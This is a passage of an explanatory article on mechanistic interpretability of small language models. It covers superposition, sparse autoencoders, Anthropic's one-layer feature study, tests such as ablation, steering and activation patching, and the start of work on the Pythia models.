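# Mapping the internal features of small language models: what they encode and how they affect responses

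## What a feature map is and how its effect on a response is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research into how a trained neural network arrives at its output. Developers design a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers (the network's parameters, or weights) until the output is good enough. Because nobody writes down the procedure the finished network follows, researchers try to work it out by examining the network's parts after training.

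A feature map is a catalogue of patterns in a network's internal activity, called features, with a description of the text that activates each one, such as Arabic script or a name that has already occurred. The more useful maps also show how the output changes when researchers switch a feature off or turn it up, because a pattern can accompany a piece of text without influencing what the network writes next.

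### How a transformer turns text into scores

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

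These models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in a form suited to analyzing its parts. The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector the model keeps at each token position. Every layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and all the layer outputs so far. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into logits.

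The model alternates between two types of layer. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token position to another. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the information at each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons, one per neuron per token. In the simplest version, this function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

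Because the stream is a sum, researchers can split a logit into the parts that each layer, head or neuron contributed. The split is only approximate, since the model rescales the stream just before the unembedding.

### Mary and John

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" recurs throughout this literature, and its sensible next word is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used sentences of this form as its test case for GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. The paper calls the task indirect object identification and measures it by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, with varying names, places and objects, the difference averaged 3.56 and was positive 99.3% of the time. In a sentence with a difference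 of 3.56, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John" (e to the power of 3.56).

Some parts of the model raise the score of every name equally because the grammar calls for a name. Taking the difference between two names' scores cancels out the effect of these parts and isolates the model's choice between the two names. However, the difference doesn't measure what makes a name likely in the first place. The probability of the correct name averaged only 49%, and most of the rest went to words that the logit difference leaves out.

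That may also explain why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy for GPT-2 small on the task, 79.7%. The prompts differ, and the study may also count correct answers more strictly, since a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank a third word first. The study chose the task because the right answer is a single token, the wording varies in controlled ways, and the model gets some prompts right and others wrong. Researchers also use the task to compare methods across architectures, according to the overview *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). One layer with two attention heads is enough to perfectly solve a simplified version in which the prompt is little more than a sequence of names.

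### Why single neurons looked unreadable

Mapping a model neuron by neuron means collecting the texts on which each neuron has a high activation and looking for what they share. For many neurons, the texts have nothing recognisable in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, in a one-layer model that the AI company Anthropic trained for study. A neuron that responds to unrelated kinds of text like this is called polysemantic. Its activation is weak evidence of what the model is processing, and switching it off disturbs how the model handles all four kinds of text.

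The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) set out and tested on very small networks. It holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, or direction in the space of activations. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but when n is large it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. When one feature is active, others with overlapping directions look slightly active too. This interference is rare if most features are absent from most texts.

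The experiment trained networks to compress a list of made-up features into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list. With five features that were always active and two numbers to store them in, the network kept only the two most important features. When the features became rare, it stored more of them, in directions that were not all at right angles to one another. A purely linear network never does this. It requires a nonlinearity such as a ReLU at the output, which can reduce small amounts of interference to zero.

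This shows that superposition can occur in networks built to allow it. It doesn't establish that superposition explains the polysemantic neurons in real language models, since these can arise in other ways. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which a model has a single on-off neuron and must tell apart four equally common situations, A to D, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but must split its prediction evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training for accurate prediction therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though the example involves no superposition.

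*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, leaves open whether the hypothesis is fundamentally true or merely useful. Work on single neurons published in 2026 has challenged the hypothesis. According to the review, "feature" still has no satisfactory formal definition. In practice, the word means a direction that someone has proposed as representing one property of the text.

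### Why researchers chose small models

"Small" here means up to about ten billion parameters. This includes networks built only for research and open models that people use, but excludes the flagship products of the large AI companies.

The most obvious reason to study small models is that they require less compute. The usual tool for finding features, the sparse autoencoder, often has more parameters than the layer it describes. For the 512 neurons of Anthropic's one-layer model, an autoencoder with 4,096 features needs about 4 million weights. Bricken and colleagues estimated that an autoencoder with 100 features per neuron would need roughly 20 billion weights for a single layer of 10,000 neurons. Testing features also takes compute, because each intervention normally requires a new run of the model. Trying thousands of features on hundreds of prompts is therefore feasible only when each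 run takes little compute.

There are also scientific reasons to study small models. A small model probably has fewer features to find, and in a model with one layer the path from a feature to the output is short and almost linear. Open weights let other groups repeat the work. Sharkey and colleagues draw a comparison with biology, where many laboratories study the same species of fruit fly. Their ideal model for shared study would be open, cheap, representative and available in several copies trained from different random starting points. They do not think the field has one yet.

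The drawback of small models is that findings may not carry over to deeper ones. Bricken and colleagues concede that their own model's linearity makes it easy to analyse but also unlike deeper models.

### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions that cut across neurons, somebody has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that learns them from examples of the first network's activations. In the form that Bricken and colleagues use, it has two steps and a training loss:

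f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

L = average over all x of ( ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ) )

Here x is the activation vector for one token, a list of n numbers. E is the encoder, a table of weights with one row per feature. The vector f holds the m feature activations, where m is usually larger than n and ReLU keeps them from being negative. D is the decoder, or dictionary. Its column dᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length fixed at one. The autoencoder subtracts the vector b at the start and adds it back at the end. The vector c gives each feature its own offset, which acts as a threshold when it is negative. x̂ is the rebuilt activation.

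The first term of the loss, ‖x − x̂‖², is the sum of the squared reconstruction errors. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of all feature activations multiplied by a constant λ that the researchers choose. A larger λ gives fewer active features per token and a worse reconstruction. Fixing the length of each dᵢ prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to compensate.

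The autoencoder's loss does not measure meaning, and its training uses no labels. People or other language models describe each feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it fires. The loss also does not measure how good a dictionary is. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would, but found none they trusted. They relied instead on a combination of reconstruction error, the share of tokens on which features fire, tests on toy data with a known answer, and direct inspection of the features.

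A case with two neurons and three features shows both how the method works and where it breaks. Let the three directions be 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

Elhage and colleagues give this same equilateral triangle as the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions. For simplicity, the neurons may take negative values, both offsets are zero, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction (multiplying matching entries and adding the results) and sets negative results to zero. Neither neuron can be interpreted on its own. The first, for example, changes whenever any of the three features is active.

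If only feature 1 is active, at strength 2, the activation is 2·d₁ = (2, 0), and the dot products are 2, −1 and −1. The interference from feature 1 is all negative, so ReLU sets it to zero, leaving the correct feature strengths, (2, 0, 0).

If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 2, the activation is 2·d₁ + 2·d₂ = (1, 1.732), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, 1 and −2. The encoder returns (1, 1, 0), which identifies the right features but at half their true strength, so the rebuilt activation is half as long as it should be. This happens because the dot product of d₁ and d₂ is −0.5, so each feature reduces the other's result by half its own strength. If all three features are active at strength 2, the directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), which no method could distinguish from that of a text with no features. The approach therefore depends on few features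 being active at once. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so feature directions can be much closer to right angles and several features can be active at a time, but interference still limits how many.

In the case of two active features, a slower method would have found the true answer, (2, 2, 0), by searching for the sparsest combination with no negative entries that reproduces (1, 1.732). Exact search of this kind generally takes too much computation for the language model itself to be doing it. Bricken and colleagues avoided such methods partly because they worried that a stronger method would find features in the activations that the model cannot use.

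The sparsity penalty itself causes some reconstruction error. With feature 1 alone at strength 2, the loss is (2 − f₁)² + λf₁, which is lowest at f₁ = 2 − λ/2 rather than at 2. In practice the total error is much larger. Sharkey and colleagues cite an extreme case from a much larger model, GPT-4. When researchers replaced its activations at one point in the network with the output of a dictionary of 16 million features, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

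### What sets a feature off, and what it does

Each feature in a dictionary has a row in the encoder, which determines when it fires, and a column in the decoder, which determines what it adds to the activation. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda repeated Bricken and colleagues' work on another one-layer model and found that a typical feature's row and column point in noticeably different directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.5 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). He attributes this to the encoder having to detect the feature without confusing it with similar ones, while the decoder only has to represent it.

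The descriptions in a feature map mostly concern what features encode. To write one, someone reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and names what they share. Sharkey and colleagues list several ways this can go wrong. People can find a plausible theme for a direction picked at random. In one study of BERT, an older language model, annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. Even a correct description shows only that the feature and the described property occur together.

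Showing how a feature affects a response requires experiments. Their results are stronger evidence because the autoencoder was trained without using the model's output. If a feature that activates on Arabic script also raises the scores of Arabic characters, the training method did not force that match.

Four kinds of test are common. To see how they differ, suppose a dictionary for GPT-2 small contains a feature that fires when a name is repeated. In the Mary-and-John sentence, it would fire at the second "John".

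The cheapest test is the direct effect on the logits, which needs no intervention. For a feature in the residual stream at the last position, the contribution to the logit difference is roughly

fᵢ × dᵢ · (u₁ − u₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the unembedding's vectors for "Mary" and "John". This tells researchers which tokens a feature promotes if nothing further happens to it. For the repeated-name feature the result is zero, and misleading. That feature is active at the position of the second "John", the prediction comes from the position of "to", and only attention heads in later layers can carry anything from one to the other. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small works in just such stages. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use that signal to steer attention away from it, and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. Only the last group has a large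 direct effect in favour of the right name.

Ablation also measures indirect effects. The researcher removes the feature, x′ = x − fᵢdᵢ, lets the model finish its computation, and measures the output again. If the repeated-name feature works as labeled, the logit difference should shrink. Setting part of the model to zero is crude, though, because later layers may rely on its usual value. Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way, so they instead replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging over the original sentences would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, which was part of what they wanted to remove.

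A part of a model can matter even if ablating it has little effect. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, other heads that normally contribute little began to do the copying. Similarly, the model still worked after any single MLP layer except the first was removed, but it failed completely when all the later ones were removed together.

Steering works in the opposite direction. The researcher adds a feature's direction while the model runs,

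x′ = x + αd

where α sets the strength, or fixes the feature at a chosen value v by adding (v − fᵢ)dᵢ. With v = 0 this is ablation again. Bricken and colleagues set features to the highest value they had observed and let the model write on. In the Mary-and-John task there is a natural candidate for steering. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the signal that stops GPT-2 small from repeating "John" mainly encodes whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Here it came second. Adding a direction for "first" ought to lower "Mary", raise "John" and, with a large enough α, turn the logit difference negative. Success would show that the direction can control the choice. It would not show that the model relies on it at ordinary strengths, and a large α can push activations to values that no real text produces, where the model may behave oddly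 for unrelated reasons.

The last test, activation patching, avoids part of that problem by using values from real text. The researcher runs the model on a second prompt, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", for which the right answer is "John", and copies one activation from that run into the same place in the original run. If the logit difference falls sharply, that place carries information about which name is repeated. The test can't detect information that is the same in both prompts. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of swapping activations between a prompt about France and one about Italy, which can show where the model's answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", but not where the model determines that the answer is a city.

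Wang and colleagues refined the method so that a swap affects only one route through the network, such as the direct one from a single head to the logits. Very few heads mattered on that route. Swapping any of three late heads lowered the logit difference considerably, while swapping either of two others raised it, so those two normally make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues guess that this hedging helps the model avoid a high loss when it is wrong.

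Swapping a whole activation is less likely to mislead researchers than swapping part of it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes an illusion in which swapping only the part of an activation that lies along chosen directions changes the output as researchers predicted, even though the model does not normally use those directions for the task. This risk is especially relevant to feature maps because a single feature is a single direction.

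## A one-layer model with 512 neurons (Anthropic, 2023)

One neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model responds to both academic citations and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues had tried training models to have readable neurons, but gave up on that approach. They then asked whether a sparse autoencoder could find readable features in the model's 512 neurons, and whether those features affect what the model writes.

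### The model and its dictionaries

The model has one attention layer followed by one MLP layer. Its residual stream has 128 dimensions, and its 512 neurons use the ReLU function. Anthropic trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a dataset that includes web pages, scientific papers, code and chat logs. The researchers guessed that long training would give cleaner features, but the model is still a very weak language model. They also trained a second model that differed only in its random starting point, to see whether the same features would form again.

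To collect data for the autoencoder, the researchers ran the model on 40 million passages and recorded the activations of all 512 neurons at 250 tokens in each passage. They used about 8 billion of these 10 billion recordings, each only once. The smallest dictionary had 512 features, one per neuron, and the largest had 131,072, or 256 per neuron. Most of the analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 features.

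Some features stop firing during the autoencoder's training, which wastes space in the dictionary. At four points, the researchers looked for these features and redirected each one toward an activation that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. Even so, 168 of the 4,096 features never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. The researchers could interpret almost none of these very rare features, and they regard them as a by-product of the training method. They excluded both groups from the later analyses, which left 3,636 features.

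### Five tests of the Arabic-script feature

One of the 3,636 features fires on text in Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which share a script. The researchers tested five claims about it: it fires on little else, it rarely misses Arabic script, its effect on the output fits that script, no single neuron does the same job, and the second model has a similar feature.

To test whether the feature fires on the right text, they needed a measure of Arabic script that didn't depend on the autoencoder. For a string of text s, they calculated

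score(s) = log [ P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) ] = log [ P(Arabic script | s) / P(Arabic script) ]

where the second form follows from Bayes' rule. Arabic characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, so a program can recognise them. The researchers set P(Arabic script | s) to 1 if every character falls in those ranges and to one in ten billion if any character doesn't. If Arabic script makes up 0.13% of all text, a purely Arabic string scores about 6.6 (using natural logarithms) and a string with a Latin letter in it scores about −16.4. Each token gets the highest score of any string that ends with it. The measure goes wrong on punctuation, which counts as non-Arabic because other scripts use it too.

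Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. A weak activation is therefore poor evidence of Arabic script, but it also changes the logits little, because the feature's effect on them is proportional to its activation. When the researchers weighted each token by the feature's activation, most of the total came from Arabic text.

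The feature also misses some Arabic. In a random sample, it failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", but another Arabic feature fired on exactly those five. The tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) often splits an Arabic character in two, and the main feature typically fires only on the second half, while a different feature fires on the first. Across 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the score, cut off at zero, is 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match.

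The researchers next examined the Arabic feature's effect on the output, starting with its direct effect on the logits. For each token t, this effect is approximately f × wₜ, where f is the feature's activation and wₜ is a fixed number, the feature's logit weight for that token. The weight is near zero for most tokens. A small, separate group has much larger weights and appears to consist of Arabic characters and fragments of them. Suppose a token has a weight of 1 and the feature's activation is 5. The feature then raises the token's logit by 5, which multiplies its odds relative to a token of weight zero by e⁵, or about 148.

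Logit weights can be misleading because they might be too small to matter, other features might always suppress Arabic tokens when this one is active, or the rescaling before the unembedding might make the approximation inaccurate. Ablation can check for all three problems. When the researchers ablated the feature throughout one short passage, the model's prediction of every token in Arabic script got worse, and its prediction of a full stop improved. In examples where the feature was about half as active, it still helped the model predict Arabic, but less. The only tokens it made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

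The researchers tested steering with the prompt "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", which is simple enough that even this model continues it as expected. Bricken's doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), reports that the model produced Arabic text when the researchers held the feature at its observed maximum. Nothing in the prompt calls for Arabic, so the feature must have caused the change.

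In a one-layer model, though, ablation and steering provide less evidence beyond the logit weights than they would in a deeper one. Because the path from feature to output is almost linear, ablation subtracts roughly f × wₜ from each logit, and holding the feature at a value v adds roughly (v − f) × wₜ. The weights and activations are therefore enough to predict much of both results. The two experiments do show that the effect is large enough to change the model's predictions and the text it generates.

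The Arabic script feature combines many neurons. Its direction has coefficients of at least 0.1 in size for 27 of the 512 neurons, and the three largest are negative. A feature that matched a single neuron would have a coefficient of 1 for that neuron and 0 for the rest. The researchers found only one neuron with any Arabic script among its 20 strongest examples, and 18 of the others were in English and one in Cyrillic. The neuron whose activations correlate best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part, and the tokens it promotes most include many Russian and Korean ones. A neuron-by-neuron map of this model would have missed Arabic script almost entirely. Bricken and colleagues find it natural for languages to share neurons, since text is rarely in two languages at once and the features would seldom interfere.

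For the last test, they trained a matching dictionary on the second model and searched it for the feature whose activations correlated best with the original's over 41 million tokens. The best match had a correlation of 0.91. Like the original, it responds to Arabic script, but it fires on less unrelated text at low activations.

### DNA, base64 and Hebrew

The researchers ran similar tests on three more features. One fires on DNA sequences written with the letters A, T, C and G, one on Hebrew, and one on base64, which encodes data as letters, digits, plus signs and slashes.

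| Feature | Correlation with the independent score | Correlation with its twin in the second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 |

A feature can correlate poorly with its independent score because the score is inaccurate. The DNA score only counts unbroken strings of the four letters, so it misses sequences with spaces, such as "TGG AGT", where the feature fires correctly. The feature also fires on punctuation that introduces a sequence, as in "5'-TCT". DNA should follow that punctuation, and ablating the feature makes the model worse at predicting the DNA letters that come next. In nearly all the sampled cases where the feature and the score disagreed, the feature was correct.

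The base64 score, by contrast, is too broad, because it also picks out hexadecimal strings (digits and the letters A to F), which have a separate feature in the dictionary. The base64 feature's effect on the output is also less clear-cut than the Arabic feature's. Arabic characters rarely appear outside Arabic text, but a token such as "fr" can be part of a base64 string or an abbreviation for French, and the feature's logit weights change gradually between tokens typical of base64 and other tokens. The neuron closest to this feature has a correlation of only 0.18 with it and also responds to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses.

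The Hebrew feature fires weakly on some other non-Latin scripts. A separate feature fires on the first half of split Hebrew characters, which may explain part of the Hebrew feature's lower correlation. No neuron had Hebrew script among its strongest examples.

Bricken and colleagues chose these four features because a simple program can recognise the text that activates them. They could not have written such a program for their feature that responds to text about fantasy games. The four cases therefore show that a dictionary can contain specific features with matching effects, but not that such features are typical.

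### How readable the typical feature is

To assess the rest, one of the authors, Adam Jermyn, rated a sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. He interpreted each one, then gave points for his confidence in the interpretation (up to 3), how well the strongly activating tokens fitted it (up to 5), how well the promoted tokens fitted it (up to 3) and how specific it was (up to 3), for a maximum of 14. He could add a point if the promoted tokens fitted imperfectly but the ones that did fit stood apart from the others.

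Many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if a rater looks only at the texts that activate them most. The researchers therefore divided each feature's or neuron's activation range into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis. The sample was small and the only rater had a stake in the result, but the gap is very large. Strong activations fitted his interpretations better than weak ones, possibly because the autoencoder learned directions at a slight angle to the ones the model uses.

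Rating by hand is slow, so the researchers also used Claude 2, a much larger Anthropic model. Claude received 49 short passages with a feature's activations marked and wrote a description of the feature. In a new conversation, it used only that description to predict the feature's activation at each token of 60 other passages. Its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. Claude also predicted from the description whether the feature would promote a given token. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

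Readable features might still reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned, because some of those patterns carry through even an untrained network. As a control, the researchers shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix and trained a dictionary on the scrambled model. Many of its features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "nature". The others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of text such as LaTeX and code, and the researchers could make little sense of them.

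On the task of predicting activations, the scrambled model's median feature scored higher than the real model's. The single-token features caused this, because they always fire on the same word and are easy to describe and predict. Among the remaining features, the real model's scored higher, and the scrambled model's did about as well as neurons. The scrambled model's features also scored no better than chance when Claude had to judge which tokens they promote. A high score for predicting activations therefore isn't enough to show that a feature reflects something the model learned. A match between what activates a feature and what it promotes is much better evidence.

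### How much of the layer the dictionary covers

A dictionary could consist entirely of readable features and still leave out most of what the layer does. To measure this, the researchers replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and compared three values of the model's prediction loss:

share recovered = (L₀ − Lₛ) / (L₀ − L)

Here L is the loss of the intact model, L₀ is the loss with every neuron set to zero, and Lₛ is the loss with the reconstruction in place. If L were 3 and L₀ were 4, a share of 79% would mean that Lₛ was 3.21. The share was 79% for the dictionary of 4,096 features and reached 94.5% for the dictionary of 131,072 features in a run with a low sparsity penalty.

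Bricken and colleagues consider these figures overestimates. Setting a whole layer to zero may damage a model unusually badly, which would make any replacement look good. In informal experiments, they got similarly high percentages by training a transformer from scratch with a small MLP layer. The 79% figure also covers every feature in the dictionary, including those that nobody can describe well, so it doesn't measure how much of the layer the researchers understand. They expect the missing part to involve a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point would require more features than the one before.

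### Larger dictionaries split features

As a dictionary grows, one broad feature often splits into several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. The dictionary with 512 features has a single base64 feature, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary with 4,096 features has three base64 features, and the one with 16,384 has many more.

Of the three features, one fires mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. This split is related to the tokenizer, which would normally merge two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is unlikely to be followed by another digit. The digit feature does have much lower logit weights for digits. The third feature puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responds particularly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. It fires on base64 strings that encode ordinary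 text. Nobody had thought to look for this distinction.

Features for common words split in the same way. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. The smallest dictionary has a feature for "the" in mathematical writing, and the tokens it promotes include "denominator" and "theorem". In the dictionary of 16,384 features, a narrower version for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". Some features merge as well as split from one dictionary size to the next, so they don't form a neat tree.

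Splitting also explains some features that at first looked like errors. Small dictionaries contain features that fire on every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. These features were puzzling because the model could adjust its predictions after "P" without using the MLP layer. In larger dictionaries, the "P" feature splits into many, each for "P" in a different context, so the small dictionary had apparently combined them into one.

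It is harder to tell whether the model itself has a separate feature for "the" in physics. It could instead have one feature for "the" and another for physics, with effects that add together. The sparsity penalty favors combining them in the autoencoder even if the model doesn't. Suppose the two features point at right angles and each has a strength of 1. Representing them separately adds 2λ to the autoencoder's loss. A single feature that points along their sum can rebuild the same activation with a strength of √2, which adds only about 1.41λ. The combined feature needs an extra dictionary entry, but a large dictionary has room for it.

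Bricken and colleagues accept that the penalty may favor combined features, but they suspect that the model itself has them to some extent. With separate features, the logits would be the sum of two boosts, one for words that follow "the" and one for words that occur in physics. Only a dedicated feature can promote the nouns that follow "the" in physics more sharply than that sum allows.

The work changed how the researchers understood superposition. In their earlier toy models, features were spread roughly evenly, which limited interference between them. In the language model, features form clusters, probably in large part because related features promote similar tokens and so need similar directions. The researchers conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would find some ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries find a coarser version of it. Anthropic's summary describes dictionary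 size as a "knob" that sets the resolution. If this is right, researchers don't need to know the correct number of features before they start, but the features in a map depend partly on the chosen dictionary size. Splitting also makes ablation harder to interpret, because removing one Arabic feature leaves the others in place.

### How alike the two models are

All four hand-picked features have close matches in the second model, but many of the others don't. The researchers matched each of the 4,096 features in the dictionary to the feature in the second model's dictionary with the most similar activations. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the two models' neurons in the same way. Part of this gap could arise because each feature had 4,096 possible matches and each neuron only 512. However, most features fire on so few tokens that high correlations should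 rarely occur by chance. Where a feature has no good match, the two models may have learned different features, or the two dictionaries may have split the same features differently. Later studies have tested more strictly whether dictionaries from different random seeds contain the same features.

Two features that fire on the same text often seem to affect the output differently on a simple comparison of their logit weights, although their effects should be the same. The logit weights of the two Arabic features have a correlation of only 0.23. In a more extreme case, two features fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citation codes such as "@pone.0082392". Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated.

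Both features in the second pair nevertheless predict the full stop after "pone" by giving it a high weight. The other tokens have small weights that differ more or less at random between the models, and there are so many of these weights that they determine the correlation. Bricken and colleagues attribute the small weights to interference. Ideally they would be zero, but a feature that shares its neurons with others can't set them all to zero. This does little harm if the tokens were already very unlikely.

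They therefore measured only effects on real text, by multiplying the feature's activation at each token by its logit weight for the token that actually comes next. By this measure, features that fire on the same text in the two models usually also help predict the same tokens.

### Features that trigger one another

The evidence so far about outputs mainly concerns the next token, but one feature can also lead to another over a longer stretch of text. The first feature makes a token more likely, and if the model generates that token and receives it back as input, the token activates the next feature. Bricken and colleagues compare these chains to finite state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed number of states.

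The shortest chain is a single feature that triggers itself. The base64 feature promotes tokens such as "Qg" and "zA", which look like more base64 and activate it again. Names in program code such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE involve two features, one that fires on words in capitals and one on underscores. Tamil characters usually take two tokens each. One feature fires on the first half of a character and predicts the second half, and another fires on the second half and predicts the first half of the next character. A chain of four features produces simple HTML with opening tags, line breaks and indentation.

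These examples come from the smallest dictionary, where chains are easy to follow because the features haven't split. In larger dictionaries, these chains become more complicated systems, but other chains also appear. One of them reproduces part of "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", a phrase from software licences that must have appeared many times in the training data. The researchers were surprised that 512 neurons could represent something so specific.

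The features in such a chain are connected through the text rather than inside the network, which has only one MLP layer. The model learned to predict the next token in text that people had written, not in its own output, so training didn't teach the features to work together. The chains follow from regularities in real text. They help to explain how an intervention at one point can change everything the model writes afterwards, since each altered token becomes part of the input for the next.

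### Which results carry over to other models

Neel Nanda replicated the study on an open one-layer model with a different nonlinear function in its MLP layer. He found that the core results held up and that many of his features were also interpretable. About 92% of his features were spread across many neurons, and only 4% corresponded closely to a single neuron.

More than half of Nanda's features fired on fewer than one token in ten thousand, and almost all of these had encoder weights pointing in the same direction. Bricken and colleagues had dismissed their own very rare features as a by-product of training the autoencoder. Nanda found the same direction with several random seeds, which suggested to him that it reflects something true about the model, but he couldn't work out what it means.

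A second one-layer model can't show whether the findings hold in deeper ones. With one layer, the MLP layer's output goes straight to the unembedding, so the researchers could interpret each feature by the tokens it promotes as well as by the text that activates it. Sometimes the promoted tokens describe the feature better. For example, the feature for "the" in mathematical writing also fires on words such as "special" and "this", which makes sense given that it predicts the rest of a noun phrase. In a deep network, a feature can act mainly through later layers, so its direct effect on the output tokens may be meaningless even if the feature is important.

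Another team, working on the same idea in parallel, got similar results from a different part of different models, which offered some reassurance. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the method to models with several layers and also found specific features, including separate ones for the apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't". One of the team's members points out in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* that they had trained their autoencoder on the residual stream rather than on the neurons of an MLP layer.

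## The Pythia models: from lists of features to grammar circuits

In a model with several layers, one feature can affect the output through other features, so a list of features doesn't explain a response by itself. Much of the early work on this problem used Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained one set of eight on the Pile, the text collection Anthropic had used for its one-layer model, and the other on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. All the models in a set processed the same text, about 300 billion tokens, in the same order, so differences between small and large models in that set can't come from their training text.

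Pythia-70M, the smallest, has 6 layers, a residual stream of 512 dimensions and about 12,000 neurons. Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers and about 524,000 neurons. Three projects from 2023 and 2024 used these models to study where a property of the text is stored, whether a dictionary can find such properties without researchers specifying them in advance, and how one feature affects another as the model predicts the next word.

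### Which properties have a neuron of their own

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) began with a list of more than 100 properties, such as whether a passage is in French or whether a token is a verb, and asked how few neurons it takes to detect each one. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, while a k-sparse probe can use at most k. It multiplies each of the k activations by a weight, adds the results and predicts that the property is present if the total is high enough.

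Choosing the neurons is difficult because a single layer of Pythia-70M has 2,048 of them, which makes about 1.4 billion possible sets of three. The researchers first discarded neurons whose average activation was similar whether or not the property was present. For small k, they then used an algorithm that provably finds the best set among the remaining neurons. For larger k, they trained a probe on many neurons, dropped the ones with the smallest weights, and repeated this until k were left.

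They scored each probe on new text with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases it finds. A probe that finds 90% of the French text but is right in only half of its positive predictions has an F1 of 0.64.

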